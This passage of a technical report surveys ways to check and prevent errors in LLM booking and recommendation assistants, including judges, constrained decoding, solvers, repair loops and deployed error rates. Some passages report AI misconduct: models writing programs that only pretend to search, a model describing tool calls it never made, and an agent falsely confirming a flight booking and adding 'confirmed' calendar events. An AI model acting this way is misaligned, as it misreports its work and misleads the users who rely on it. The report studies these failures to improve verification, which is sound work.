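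| Elm is on floor 2 | Floor 2 | Confirmed |
| Elm has video | Yes | Confirmed |
| No other floor-2 room has video | Cedar and Fir | Contradicted |

The checker then goes through the request:

| Hard constraint | Elm, 11:00–12:00 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Room for 7 people | 8 seats | Yes |
| Floor 2 | Floor 2 | Yes |
| Video | Yes | Yes |
| 60 minutes between 10:00 and 12:00 | 11:00–12:00 | Yes |
| Free throughout | Booked from 11:30 | No |

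Half of the claims and four of the five constraints pass, so an average score would hide the failed constraint. The checker should reject any recommendation that breaks a hard constraint, as TREK's scoring program does for trips.

Checking the claims alone is not enough, because a recommendation can be accurate and still not meet the user's requirements. Every claim in "Delta at 10:00; it has 10 seats and is free all morning" is true, but the room is on the wrong floor and has no video.

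### Checking the checker's reading

A language model that splits an answer into claims may extract one that the answer never made. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TOPBENCH*, built a safeguard against this. Their benchmark has 779 questions that call for predictions from past records, such as a new customer's likely insurance bill. For written answers, an LLM judge extracts the prediction and copies the words that state it. A program then verifies the extraction in up to three steps:

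1. It standardizes the formatting and looks for the quoted words in the answer. A similarity of 0.8 out of 1 is enough, so "increase" can match "increased".
2. It converts numbers and units to a common form. "1.5k" becomes 1,500, "10 ± 2" becomes the range from 8 to 12, and "more than 100" counts only as a lower limit.
3. If neither step settles the matter, another language model decides whether the extracted claim follows from the answer, as "increased significantly" follows from "skyrocketed".

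People checked 72 extractions and agreed with 71. The exception came from an answer that ambiguously offered several options.

These steps establish only that a claim is in the answer, not that it is true. If an answer wrongly said Elm has 12 seats, the extraction "12 seats" would pass, and the checker would find the error only by comparing it with Elm's record. Loose text matching can also pass a claim that contradicts the answer, because all the words of "Elm is free at 11:00" appear in the same order in "Elm is not free at 11:00".

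The choice of judge still affected the results. When Ji and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the overall score fell by 2.6 points out of 100, but scores for individual tasks moved by up to 7.6. The benchmark avoids this problem in tasks that require a ranked or filtered list as a file, because a program scores the file without a judge.

### Testing a reason against its evidence

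A recommendation is easier to check if the model has to cite the evidence for each reason. In the decision tests in *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses an option, such as a financial product, for a user. It receives short, numbered items of evidence in random order, some reliable and some written to manipulate it. It then gives its choice and one to four reasons, citing the supporting items by number for each reason.

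An LLM judge knows which items are reliable and grades every reason separately, using only the cited items:

| Verdict | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-grounded | 85–100 | The cited evidence fully establishes the reason |
| Minor overreach | 50–84 | The core is right, but the wording is too strong |
| Partially grounded | 1–49 | The evidence supports only a limited part |
| Unsupported | 0 | The evidence does not establish the reason |
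| Contradicted | 0 | The evidence conflicts with the reason |
| Manipulation-driven | 0 | The reason is based on a manipulative item |

Suppose the answer about Elm had cited Elm's row for "the only floor-2 room with video". The row supports the floor and the video but not "only", so the reason would be partially grounded at best. The judge could not label it contradicted, because the answer didn't cite the rows for Cedar and Fir.

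The judge also does not assess whether the agent made the right choice, which a program checks separately. After training that rewarded both good choices and well-supported reasons, Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.6% for its reasons but chose correctly only 71.3% of the time. The score for reasons, which the paper calls "faithfulness", measures only whether the records support those reasons.

A model can raise this score by making fewer claims. The trained models gave fewer reasons, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to models leaving out poorly supported claims. That may be good for users, but an assistant that mentioned only a room's floor could get a perfect score while omitting everything else the user needed to know.

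The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of four human raters on 60 cases. All 60 came from one small trained model, so the agreement might be lower for models that make subtler errors.

### Five kinds of checker

An entailment model is a program trained to decide whether one text supports or contradicts another. Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. These two methods, fixed rules, LLM judges and human review have different strengths:

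| Checker | Catches | Often misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Nonexistent options, wrong values, clashes | Loosely worded claims and errors nobody wrote a rule for | Work to set up, then very little |
| Entailment model | Statements that a short text contradicts or doesn't support | Arithmetic and claims about many rows | Often needs labeled examples, then little |
| LLM judge | Unsupported claims in free wording | Subtle errors and facts outside its prompt | At least one model call per answer |
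| Repeated sampling | Answers that change from run to run | Errors that the model repeats | Several extra answers |
| Human review | Misread requests and unexpected problems | Details that reviewers don't look up | The most time and money |

Small entailment models can do no better than guessing when they check text written from structured data. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on such texts, all written by language models, using AUROC. This is the chance that a detector gives a random bad text a higher risk score than a random good one, where 50% is guessing. DeBERTa-v3, already trained on entailment, scored 49.0% on these texts but 81.6% on answers to questions. GPT-5.4-mini, used as a judge without special training, scored 86.8%. The much smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 79.0% to 93.4% after training on labeled examples, so a company with enough examples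 may not need a large judge.

DeBERTa had an F1 score of 78.3% on the texts from structured data, but if about 64% of those texts contained errors, a detector that flagged every text would get the same score.

LLM judges that read tables also make mistakes. Saha and colleagues divided the work among three models: one plans the check, another carries it out and a third reviews the result. On two sets of claims about scientific tables, their best configurations scored 0.71 and 0.90 on variants of F1, where 1 is a perfect score. Dividing the work helped small models most. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.86 on the easier set when a different model did the reviewing, while a 235-billion-parameter model barely improved.

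A judge can also notice a problem without anyone acting on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic quality gate flagged none. In another batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

The LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation of an order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and the gate ignored those scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed test. The zero therefore reflects how the developers set up the judge and the gate, not what the judge could detect. The judge did miss wrong prices because it didn't compare them with the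 cart, but a fixed rule could make that comparison.

Human reviewers raise false alarms too. In a third batch, reviewers reported 147 suspected problems, and a second round that tried to refute each one confirmed only 85. People also overlook errors that take a lookup to detect, as in the pilot by Zheng and colleagues. Reviewers need to see the relevant records as well as the answer.

### Detecting wrong database queries

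If a language model writes the queries, a wrong query can produce a wrong verdict. *Never the Number* (2026) describes how a query on a plausible but incorrect column can return a number of about the right size. A checker that read a hotel's weekday price instead of its weekend price could confirm a false claim, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tested which signals expose such errors. GPT-4o-mini wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language, for 800 questions. Only 45.1% returned the same result as a query written by a person. The signals had these AUROC scores:

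| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50.0% |
| Repeated attempts return the same result | 61.3% |
| The model assigns the query a high probability | 66.9% |
| Repeated attempts produce the same query | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o judges the query correct | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query correct | 77.6% |
| Both judges combined | 82.2% |

In this test, queries that ran were no more likely to be correct than queries that didn't. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, is more favorable to running queries as a check, but notes that it adds delay, takes more computing power and requires a safe environment. Repeated attempts help somewhat.

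Combining judges from two companies helped because they made different errors, but the system still had to leave 73% of the questions unanswered to bring the error rate among the rest down to 24%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones should write better queries, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. When the stronger GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC as a judge fell from 72.4% to 67.7%.

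Richardson also trained smaller models to recognize wrong queries. They scored 77% to 80% on databases they had seen in training but about 66% on new ones. A hotel chain with one stable database could use such a model, but would probably have to retrain it after reorganizing the tables.

Asking the model to review its own query raised the share of correct queries only from 45.1% to 46.8%, and the model gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 90%. *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (2025) describes a method that estimates the chance of error for each part of a query. This could direct a reviewer to one doubtful filter, such as "floor = 3".

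A room checker can avoid much of this trouble because most of the claims it checks take one of a few standard forms. A developer can write and test the query for overlapping bookings once, and the program then only has to fill in the room and the times.

### When errors are rare

A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct answers that it clears. Suppose that 2% of a service's recommendations contain an error, and that the checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. For 10,000 recommendations, the expected numbers are:

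| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The checker flags 6.7% of the recommendations, more than three times the true error rate. Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are real errors, so a reviewer would read almost four answers for each error found.

Catching more errors would barely raise the share of flags that are real, which would be 29% even with a sensitivity of 100%. With the original sensitivity, raising specificity to 99.5% would cut false alarms from 490 to 49 and bring the share to 79%. Exact rules for names, times and prices are therefore useful even if they cover only some errors, as long as they rarely flag a correct answer.

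The flagged rate combines real errors and false alarms:

```
flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate
             + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)
            / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

          = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1)
          = 0.017 / 0.85
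          = 0.02
```

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They apply it to the share of correct answers, but it also works for the share of errors. In practice, nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance, so people must label a sample of answers to estimate them.

A small mistake in the specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same flagged rate would imply a true error rate of 0.8% instead of 2%. At 96%, it would imply 3.1%. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only to 2.3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rare violations of content rules, where false alarms cause most of the error in the measured rate.

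Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty, which can be used to work out how many labels the correction needs. Suppose people label 500 correct and 100 wrong answers to calibrate the checker, which then processes 10,000 new ones. The 95% margin of error around the 2% estimate would be about 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero or above 4%. If people instead checked 600 randomly chosen answers, the margin would be about 1.1 points. When errors are rare, a modest amount of human review can therefore give a better estimate than a corrected checker, although the checker can still find individual errors in the answers people didn't review.

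The correction fails if the checker can't tell good answers from bad. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A gate that never flags anything, like the one for the coffee brand, has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. The formula then gives 0/0, so the true error rate could be anything.

### Errors that the records can't reveal

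A checker that reads the same outdated table as the model will confirm the model's mistake. If the checker uses a copy from 8:00 and at 9:00 someone books the Elm room for 10:00, it will still label "Elm is free at 10:00" as confirmed. Reading the live database would fix this, but the checker would still miss a colleague who uses the room without booking it.

A missing column, such as the one for whiteboards, leaves a claim undecided, but an empty cell can lead a checker to the wrong verdict. If Delta's video entry were blank, a query for rooms with video would leave Delta out, and a careless checker would confirm that "Delta has no video" although nobody had recorded whether it does. Such gaps are common in real data. In TOPBENCH, 47.3% of the tables supplied with the questions had missing values, though on average less than 3% of the cells were empty.

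The checker may also misunderstand the request in the same way as the model. If both read "7 people" as "at least 6 seats", Cedar at 10:30 passes every check. Ji and colleagues found a broader misunderstanding in TOPBENCH, where models often looked up past cases when the user wanted a prediction. A past insurance bill can match the table exactly without answering the question. When the researchers told Qwen3-Instruct the type of task and which column to predict, its accuracy on single predictions rose from 0.43 to 0.56 out of 1.

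A second model that reads the request independently might notice such a misunderstanding, but not if the request is ambiguous. If a user asks on a Wednesday for a room "next Friday", a checker can verify whether Elm is free on each of the next two Fridays, but only the user knows which one they mean.

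## Designs that prevent errors before the user sees them

A checker that only labels errors leaves someone else to deal with them. A booking service can instead build its assistant so that some errors can't occur and the program corrects others before it shows the answer. There are four main designs, and a service can combine them:

| Design | Input | Output | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
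| Restrict the output | Request and valid names | A name that exists | A real option that doesn't suit the user |
| Filter, then rank | Request and records | A choice from a list of suitable options | A wrong filter, or a pick from outside the list |
| Translate, then solve | Request and records | The best option under the written constraints | Constraints that misstate the request |
| Draft, check, repair | Request, records and draft | A corrected answer or a standard sentence | Errors that the check misses or the repair adds |

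### Allowing only names that exist

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it knows. A program can step in at this point and rule out any token that would lead to a name outside the records. To do so, it stores the valid names in a prefix tree, where names that begin the same way share a branch. If the office puts the floor in front of each room's name, the tree looks like this:

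```
start
├── 2-
│   ├── Cedar
│   ├── Elm
│   └── Fir
└── 5-
    └── Delta
```

The model has to begin with "2-" or "5-". After "2-", the program allows only Cedar, Elm and Fir, so the model can't invent "2-Birch" or move Delta to floor 2. Suppose the model would have preferred Birch. The program sets Birch's probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.50:

| | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Fir |
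|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| After | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The most likely answer is now Cedar, which is too small for seven people. The booking system would have rejected Birch but will accept Cedar, so the restriction has made the error harder to notice. The tree also needs a branch for "no suitable room", because otherwise the model has to name a room even when none qualifies.

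An early token can also commit the model to a poor branch. Once the model has written "5-", for example, Delta is the only option left. In their review of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues describe systems that use constrained beam search, which follows several partial names at once and keeps the most probable ones.

Their review covers other ways to avoid invented items. One system lets the model write freely and then replaces the result with the most similar real item. If it replaced Birch with Elm, any explanation the model had already written would still describe Birch. Other systems give each item a short code based on its description. This reduces inventions but doesn't rule them out, because the model may produce a code that belongs to no item. A code with three parts and 256 possible values for each part allows almost 17 million combinations, and a catalog of 890,000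 toys would use about 5% of them. Still other systems don't generate names. They represent the user and every item as lists of numbers and return the closest items, though Wang and colleagues consider it an open question how best to connect a language model to such a system.

None of these methods restricts what the model writes after the name. The model can give a valid name, such as "2-Elm", and still claim in the next sentence that 2-Elm has a whiteboard when it doesn't.

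### Filtering the records first

For the original room request, with meetings starting every 15 minutes, a program can apply the hard constraints and find four options: Elm at 10:00, 10:15 or 10:30, and Fir at 11:00. It puts these in the prompt, and the model ranks them and explains its choice. The prompt omits Cedar and Delta, so the model has little opportunity to recommend a room that is too small or on the wrong floor.

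Wang and colleagues warn that giving the model a candidate list reduces picks from outside the list but can't eliminate them. When Yuan and colleagues tested skill recommendations, a few invented names remained even with a list. If there are four options, a service can block these answers by asking the model for an option's number and rejecting anything except 1 to 4.

Large catalogs don't fit in a prompt, as Wang and colleagues point out. An exact filter on dates or price may shorten the list enough to fit. A search for similar items may leave out the right one, as happened with most of the films in the conversations that Kapetanovic and colleagues studied.

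An exact filter needs exact conditions, which people often leave out. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *I Want It That Way*, asked 64 employees of a technology company to write scheduling requests as they would to a chat assistant. Of the 114 requests, 57% didn't give the meeting's length, 28% gave no time frame and 4% didn't say who should attend. The researchers' scheduling system, MeetMate, collects these three details in a form, so the model doesn't have to guess them.

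A form can't supply every scheduling constraint. One participant needed to meet before picking up a child, and others knew that a colleague's calendar didn't show the colleague's real working hours. A filter that relies on the calendar will treat times when these people are unavailable as free.

### Booking by slot number

Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, combined restricted identifiers with filtered records in CareConnect, a medical appointment assistant based on GPT-4o. Its search tool returns available appointments, each with an identifier tied to one doctor. To book an appointment, the model must submit both the appointment's identifier and the doctor's. Before changing the database, a program checks that the two identifiers belong together and match the earlier search results.

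CareConnect completed 624 of 680 artificial scenarios (91.8%). The 680 included 280 scenarios that tested requests for information or safety rules, such as refusing to give medical advice. The other 400 covered bookings, changes and difficult cases such as a fully booked day, and CareConnect completed 360 of them (90.0%).

The study doesn't show how much the safeguards helped, because the researchers didn't test the assistant without them. They compared the assistant with human receptionists, but took the receptionists' 85% success rate from industry estimates instead of measuring it on the same scenarios.

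The model chose the wrong tool or wrong details in 179 of 3,462 tool calls, and Hasan and colleagues report that the checks stopped all of these errors before they reached the database. Stopping a bad call doesn't complete the user's task, though. Of the 56 failures, 21 involved conflicting requirements for which the assistant didn't negotiate an alternative, and 18 occurred when it lost track of earlier details in a long conversation. Another 11 came from ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" in a message sent on a Thursday. Checking identifiers can miss these date errors because an appointment on the wrong Friday can still have a valid identifier.

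### Turning the request into constraints

MeetMate is an early example of a system in which the model translates and a program chooses. When a user adds a preference in the chat, one language model component decides whether the available data can settle it. Another writes a short Python function that returns 1 if a possible meeting time meets the preference and 0 if it doesn't. A program then scores every time *t*:

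```
score(t) = w₁ × f₁(t) + w₂ × f₂(t) + … + wₙ × fₙ(t)
```

Each *f* is one of these functions, and its weight *w* reflects its priority. The weights make each preference count for more than all the less important ones combined. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, a time that meets only the top preference scores 4 and beats a time that meets the other two, which scores 3. The program returns the time with the highest score.

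Because the program checks every candidate time, it can't overlook one. It is also fast, taking less than ten seconds for 100,000 candidate times and 10,000 preferences, according to Lawless and colleagues. But the highest-scoring time may still break a hard constraint, so a service should remove unacceptable times before scoring and tell the user if none remain.

The quality of the result depends on how well the model translates each preference into a function. The researchers compared GPT-4's functions with ones programmers had written for the same preferences. When a model first shortened each preference to a plain rule, 97.2% of the functions ran. Of the time slots these functions accepted, 95.8% met the preference, and the functions accepted 94.0% of all the slots that met it. Even with averages this high, a few functions could be completely wrong.

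In a trial with ten people, MeetMate ran on the older GPT-3, and the researchers counted 14 errors, 8 of them in the functions. One user wanted a meeting to start after 11:00, and the model wrote a function that accepted only earlier times:

```
return candidate_time.start.hour < 11
```

Another function counted any meeting that ended at 12:00 or later as an afternoon meeting, although the user expected afternoon meetings to start after 13:00. When the model reversed a request to meet within 24 hours, a participant formed a mistaken theory of how the system worked. The participants couldn't find the real cause because they couldn't see the functions.

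Newer systems use the same division of labor for harder problems. In Sharma and Sharma's scheduling tests, GPT-5.4 produced feasible schedules more than four times as often when it wrote code for a solver. *LLMAP* (2025), which plans routes with several errands, reports better results on every measure when the language model only interpreted the request and a separate search program found the route than when the language model planned the route itself. The language model can still misinterpret the request, and *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) lists inaccurate extraction of information from ordinary language among the main limitations of solver-based planning.

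A model can also write a program that doesn't really search. Amonkar and colleagues found programs that returned a plan the model had already worked out in its reasoning. One printed that plan. Another calculated the times but considered only one itinerary. A third searched every possibility but broke ties in a way that produced the expected answer. The tie-break may be harmless if the plan is valid, but a program that prints a plan repeats any mistake in it.

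A developer can test for this by adding a booking that blocks the recommended slot and running the program again. If the program still returns the same slot, it isn't using the calendar. Giving the model only the column names, not the bookings, would prevent the problem because the model couldn't work out the answer beforehand.

### A perfect answer to the wrong question

Suppose the group no longer cares about the floor but asks for a room near the lobby, which is on floor 1. The records show that Elm is a six-minute walk from the lobby and Fir is one minute away. Cedar is still too small, and Delta still has no video. The solver picks the earliest start among the rooms that qualify, so its answer depends on how the model translates "near the lobby":

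| | Rule for "near the lobby" | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the group meant | At most two minutes' walk | Fir at 11:00 |
| What the model wrote | Floor 1 or 2 | Elm at 10:00 |

Elm at 10:00 is the best answer to the question the model wrote. Running the solver again would give the same result, and a checker that used the model's rule would approve it. Someone has to compare the rule with the original request to find the error. The assistant can tell the group that it looked for rooms on floors 1 and 2, which gives them a chance to correct the rule.

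*LLMAP* describes a similar problem with a route solver. The solver tended to return routes that went straight from the start to the destination and skipped every errand, since this avoided breaking the constraints. When the developers required it to include the errands, its routes completed them within the time limit but broke rules about how the errands depended on each other.

The explanation needs its own check, even if the solver chose correctly. A model that receives only "Elm, 10:00" may add that Elm is the suitable room closest to the lobby, which the walking times contradict. MeetMate reduces this risk by giving the model a list of the preferences that a time meets and misses, and asking for a one-sentence summary. Lawless and colleagues saw no invented content in these summaries during the trial.

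However, a summary can match the list and still be false. If the function for "after 11:00" is reversed, the program lists 10:00 as meeting that preference, and the model's summary will repeat the error. A checker must compare the explanation with the calendar and the request, using the claim-by-claim procedure from the previous section. The service also can't rely on users to catch these errors, since several participants in the trial didn't read the explanations.

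### Checking and repairing a draft

A service can also hold back the model's full answer until it passes a check. If the draft recommends Elm at 11:00, the checker reports that someone has booked the room from 11:30, and the model tries again with this information. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program instead fills in a template from the records: "Elm is free from 10:00 to 11:00. It has 8 seats and video." Templates were accurate but unpopular in Mehta's study, so they make sense as a fallback.

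*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to travel plans. One language model agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants, and a second lists the constraints, including unstated ones such as returning to the starting city. A planner drafts the trip, and a checker reports any violations to the planner. If the checker concludes that no plan can work with the options found so far, another agent suggests new searches.

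With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS produced fully correct plans for 44.4% of 180 TravelPlanner trips, compared with 23.3% for the best of four other methods. On a set of 1,000 trips, the rates were 35.0% and 22.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rates on the larger set were lower, at 18.0% for ATLAS and 12.1% for the best alternative.

Checking the plan accounts for only part of the improvement. On the 180 trips, a single search followed by a single draft succeeded 20.6% of the time. One round of checking raised this to 29.4%, but three rounds reached only 31.1%. Allowing new searches then raised it to 44.4%. Rewriting a family's plan won't help if none of the hotels the agent found accepts children.

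Choi and colleagues also report that, with live web searches, only 26.1% of the system's plans were correct at first. The researchers then told the system which constraints it had broken, and its success rate reached 83.9% after three turns. A traveler might not provide this feedback. A simpler agent that received the same kind of feedback reached 58.9%.

In *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026), the agent looks for the earliest step that went wrong, keeps everything before it and redoes the rest, because rewriting an entire plan can damage parts that were already correct. For example, if the agent chose a hotel that was too expensive, it can keep the flight it chose earlier. Before answering, the agent checks the finished plan against every requirement, because a plan can exceed the budget even if each booking looks reasonable.

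The researchers tested PIVOT on DeepPlanning's travel and shopping tasks. In one version, the agent judged its own work. In the other, the benchmark's grading program told it which constraints it had broken, but not how to fix them. The travel score gives partial credit, while the shopping score is the percentage of tasks that were entirely correct:

| Task and model | Plain agent | PIVOT, own judgment | PIVOT, grading program |
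|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| Travel, Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 89.2 |
| Shopping, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.8 | 55.8 | 98.3 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 94% matches the rise from 50.8 to 98.3, which required the grading program. When the same model judged its own answers, it gained only 5 points. Zhang and colleagues call the version with the grading program an upper bound that a service could not deploy. But a booking service can write exact checks for capacity, price and clashes, and these results suggest that such checks help far more than asking the model whether its answer looks right.

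A program could easily prevent some of the remaining errors by copying prices and times directly from the records. In 27 of 112 failed travel runs, an automated check found that the plan conflicted with the user's request or the search results. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value but wrote a wrong one in the final plan.

Removing PIVOT's final check lowered the travel score by an average of 13.3 points across five models. This drop may overstate the check's benefit, because the check may partly make up for harm that the other steps cause. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4, well below the plain agent's 86.0.

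Unnecessary repairs are another risk. When the researchers studied a competing method with Claude Opus 4.6, they found 95 corrections of problems that didn't exist, 40 of which made the plan worse. False alarms waste a human reviewer's time, but in an automatic repair loop they can turn a correct recommendation into a wrong one.

### When the model decides whether to look

A search tool or solver can't prevent an error if the model answers without using it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how six open-weight models decide whether to use a tool in 18 kinds of task. In one, the model finds free slots in a calendar, with two or three meetings in the easy version and 15 or more in the hard one. Without tools, the models averaged 69.4% on easy problems and 15.5% on hard ones across all the tasks.

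When tools were available, the models tended to use them too often. On the 15 kinds of task that needed at most a short lookup or calculation, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls for 750 easy problems. Telling models that tools were expensive discouraged necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. Under this instruction, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy problems and 42.4 on hard ones for each reduction of one call per problem.

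Asking the models to think first sometimes lowered their accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B described the calls it would make but never made them, and its accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 47.9%. In a booking chat, a user could easily take "I'll check the calendar" to mean that the assistant had checked it.

The models' internal states predicted whether they needed a tool much better than their written reasoning did. Sun and colleagues used this signal to start each response with a sentence for or against using a tool. On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A booking service usually can't use this method because it has no access to the model's internal states.

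Saving calls hardly matters for room bookings, because looking up one room's bookings takes almost no computation, while a missed clash gives two groups the same room at the same time. The service's own program can run the overlap test on every recommendation, whether or not the model calls it.

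## Error rates in services that people use

Companies rarely publish how often their assistants make booking errors. One exception is Hippocratic AI, whose phone agent Polaris talks to patients and makes medical appointments. At the primary care call centers of WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the agent handles more than half of the appointments patients make by phone. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) is Hippocratic AI's evaluation of its own product, and the company has an interest in good results.

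### Checking a booking during the call

Polaris combines a main language model, which talks to the patient, with more than thirty supervisor models and several checkers. The checker for appointments, called the online verifier, uses both fixed rules and language models. The checks around a booking work roughly like this:

1. Before the agent changes anything, the system validates the details it is about to submit.
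2. The verifier confirms that the appointment the agent proposes exists in the scheduling system.
3. After the booking, the verifier queries the scheduling system again. If the booking didn't go through, the agent can correct the mistake while the patient is still on the line.
4. Within minutes, other models look for errors that remain, so that staff can call the patient back.

The main target is the false confirmation, in which the agent tells a patient that they have an appointment when they don't. The paper gives two sets of error rates:

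| Rate | System | Error counted |
|---|---|---|
| 23.1% | GPT-4o | Booking errors |
| 13.7% | Polaris's main model alone | Booking errors |
| 0.1% | Full Polaris system | Booking errors |
| 0.49% | Polaris without the online verifier | False confirmations |
| 0.13% | Polaris with the online verifier | False confirmations |

The first three rates come from a summary table that doesn't define a booking error or give the number of calls. The table lists them under real conversations but doesn't specify whether GPT-4o spoke to patients or the company replayed recorded calls. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the company chose it because many voice services used it by default, so the 23.1% rate is a poor guide to current models.

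The last two rates come from an audit of "thousands" of interactions related to scheduling. At these rates, the agent would make 49 false confirmations per 10,000 interactions without the verifier and 13 with it. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the later check caught the remaining false confirmations. But if the audit relied on the same checks, it would have missed the same errors. The rates may also be based on few cases. If the audit covered 3,000 interactions, for example, 0.13% would be four cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.34%.

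The main model's 13.7% is 28 times the 0.49% in the audit, probably because the two rates measure different things. A booking error could be a wrong doctor, a wrong time or a request the agent failed to complete, and none of these has to involve a false confirmation. The audited interactions may also include calls in which nobody booked anything, which would lower the rate. And the supervisor models may have helped the agent in the audit even when the verifier was off.

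The 0.1% for the full system is harder to explain. If false confirmations count as booking errors, the booking error rate on the same calls must be at least 0.13%. That could round to 0.1%, but only if false confirmations made up almost all the remaining errors. The 0.1% may instead be the rate of false confirmations alone, or the rate after the later check. In either case, the drop from 13.7% to 0.1% would compare different measures and overstate how much the full system helps. The drop from 0.49% to 0.13% is smaller but better evidence for the verifier, because both rates measure the same error.

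Polaris also fills in forms from its conversations. In the company's audit of these forms, human experts rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of calls. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields, but 0.58% and 0.44% of the calls had at least one corrected field, so the error rate depends heavily on whether fields or calls are counted. Of the calls with an error, 60% had problems with speech recognition or with how the service was set up. A booking verifier can miss such problems because an appointment on a misheard date still exists in the scheduling system.

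The medical assistant that Hasan and colleagues built failed 15 of 130 scripted tests on changing appointments, or 11.5%. A patient can phone the office after a visible failure, but a false confirmation is worse because it leaves the patient no reason to call.

False confirmations can also spread to other records. In a test described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told the user that a flight booking was complete without ever verifying that it had gone through. The agent also created two events in a real Google Calendar, with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", so anyone who checked the calendar would have found the trip there.

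### What travelers report

Surveys cover many assistants at once, but they measure what users noticed. Greetwell (2026) commissioned an online survey of 1,000 US adults who had taken an overnight leisure trip in the previous year. The survey took place in August 2026, and Greetwell published the results in September. Of the respondents, 485 had used or tried AI for travel. They reported these problems, and could choose more than one:

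| Problem with an AI recommendation | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Incorrect prices, hours or other details | 27% |
| Fully booked or unavailable | 21% |
| Wrong for what they asked | 17% |
| A place, tour or activity that didn't exist | 16% |
| A business that had permanently closed | 10% |
| At least one problem | 55% |

The "one in six" in the headlines is this 16%, or about 78 people. With a sample this size, the margin of error is at least 3 percentage points either way.

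Greetwell, a travel concierge company according to KRDO's *Survey* (2026), could gain customers if travelers distrust AI. The article gives few details about which assistants people used or whether those assistants could search live prices and availability. Only 11% of all respondents had used AI to both plan a trip and book something, so most of the experiences probably come from planning.

It would be wrong to conclude that one in six AI travel recommendations is invented. A user who has received many recommendations needs only one bad one to count. If every user received n recommendations, and each had the same independent chance p of being invented, the share of users with at least one would be:

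```
share of users = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

Setting this share to 16% gives the following values of p:

| Recommendations per user | Share of recommendations invented |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

Judging by Greetwell's description of the method, respondents weren't asked how many recommendations they had received, so any of these rates could fit the survey. The calculation also assumes that users noticed every invention, but someone who never tried to visit a recommended place might not have found out that it didn't exist. Respondents could also have overreported inventions by mistaking a closed or renamed café for an invented one.

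A second survey had similar results for errors in general. According to TravelMole's *Study* (2026), the travel platform Civitatis surveyed more than 7,000 travelers, and nearly half of those who had used AI to plan a trip had encountered incorrect or outdated information, especially about opening hours, prices and availability. Civitatis, too, sells travel services, and its figure is again a share of users.

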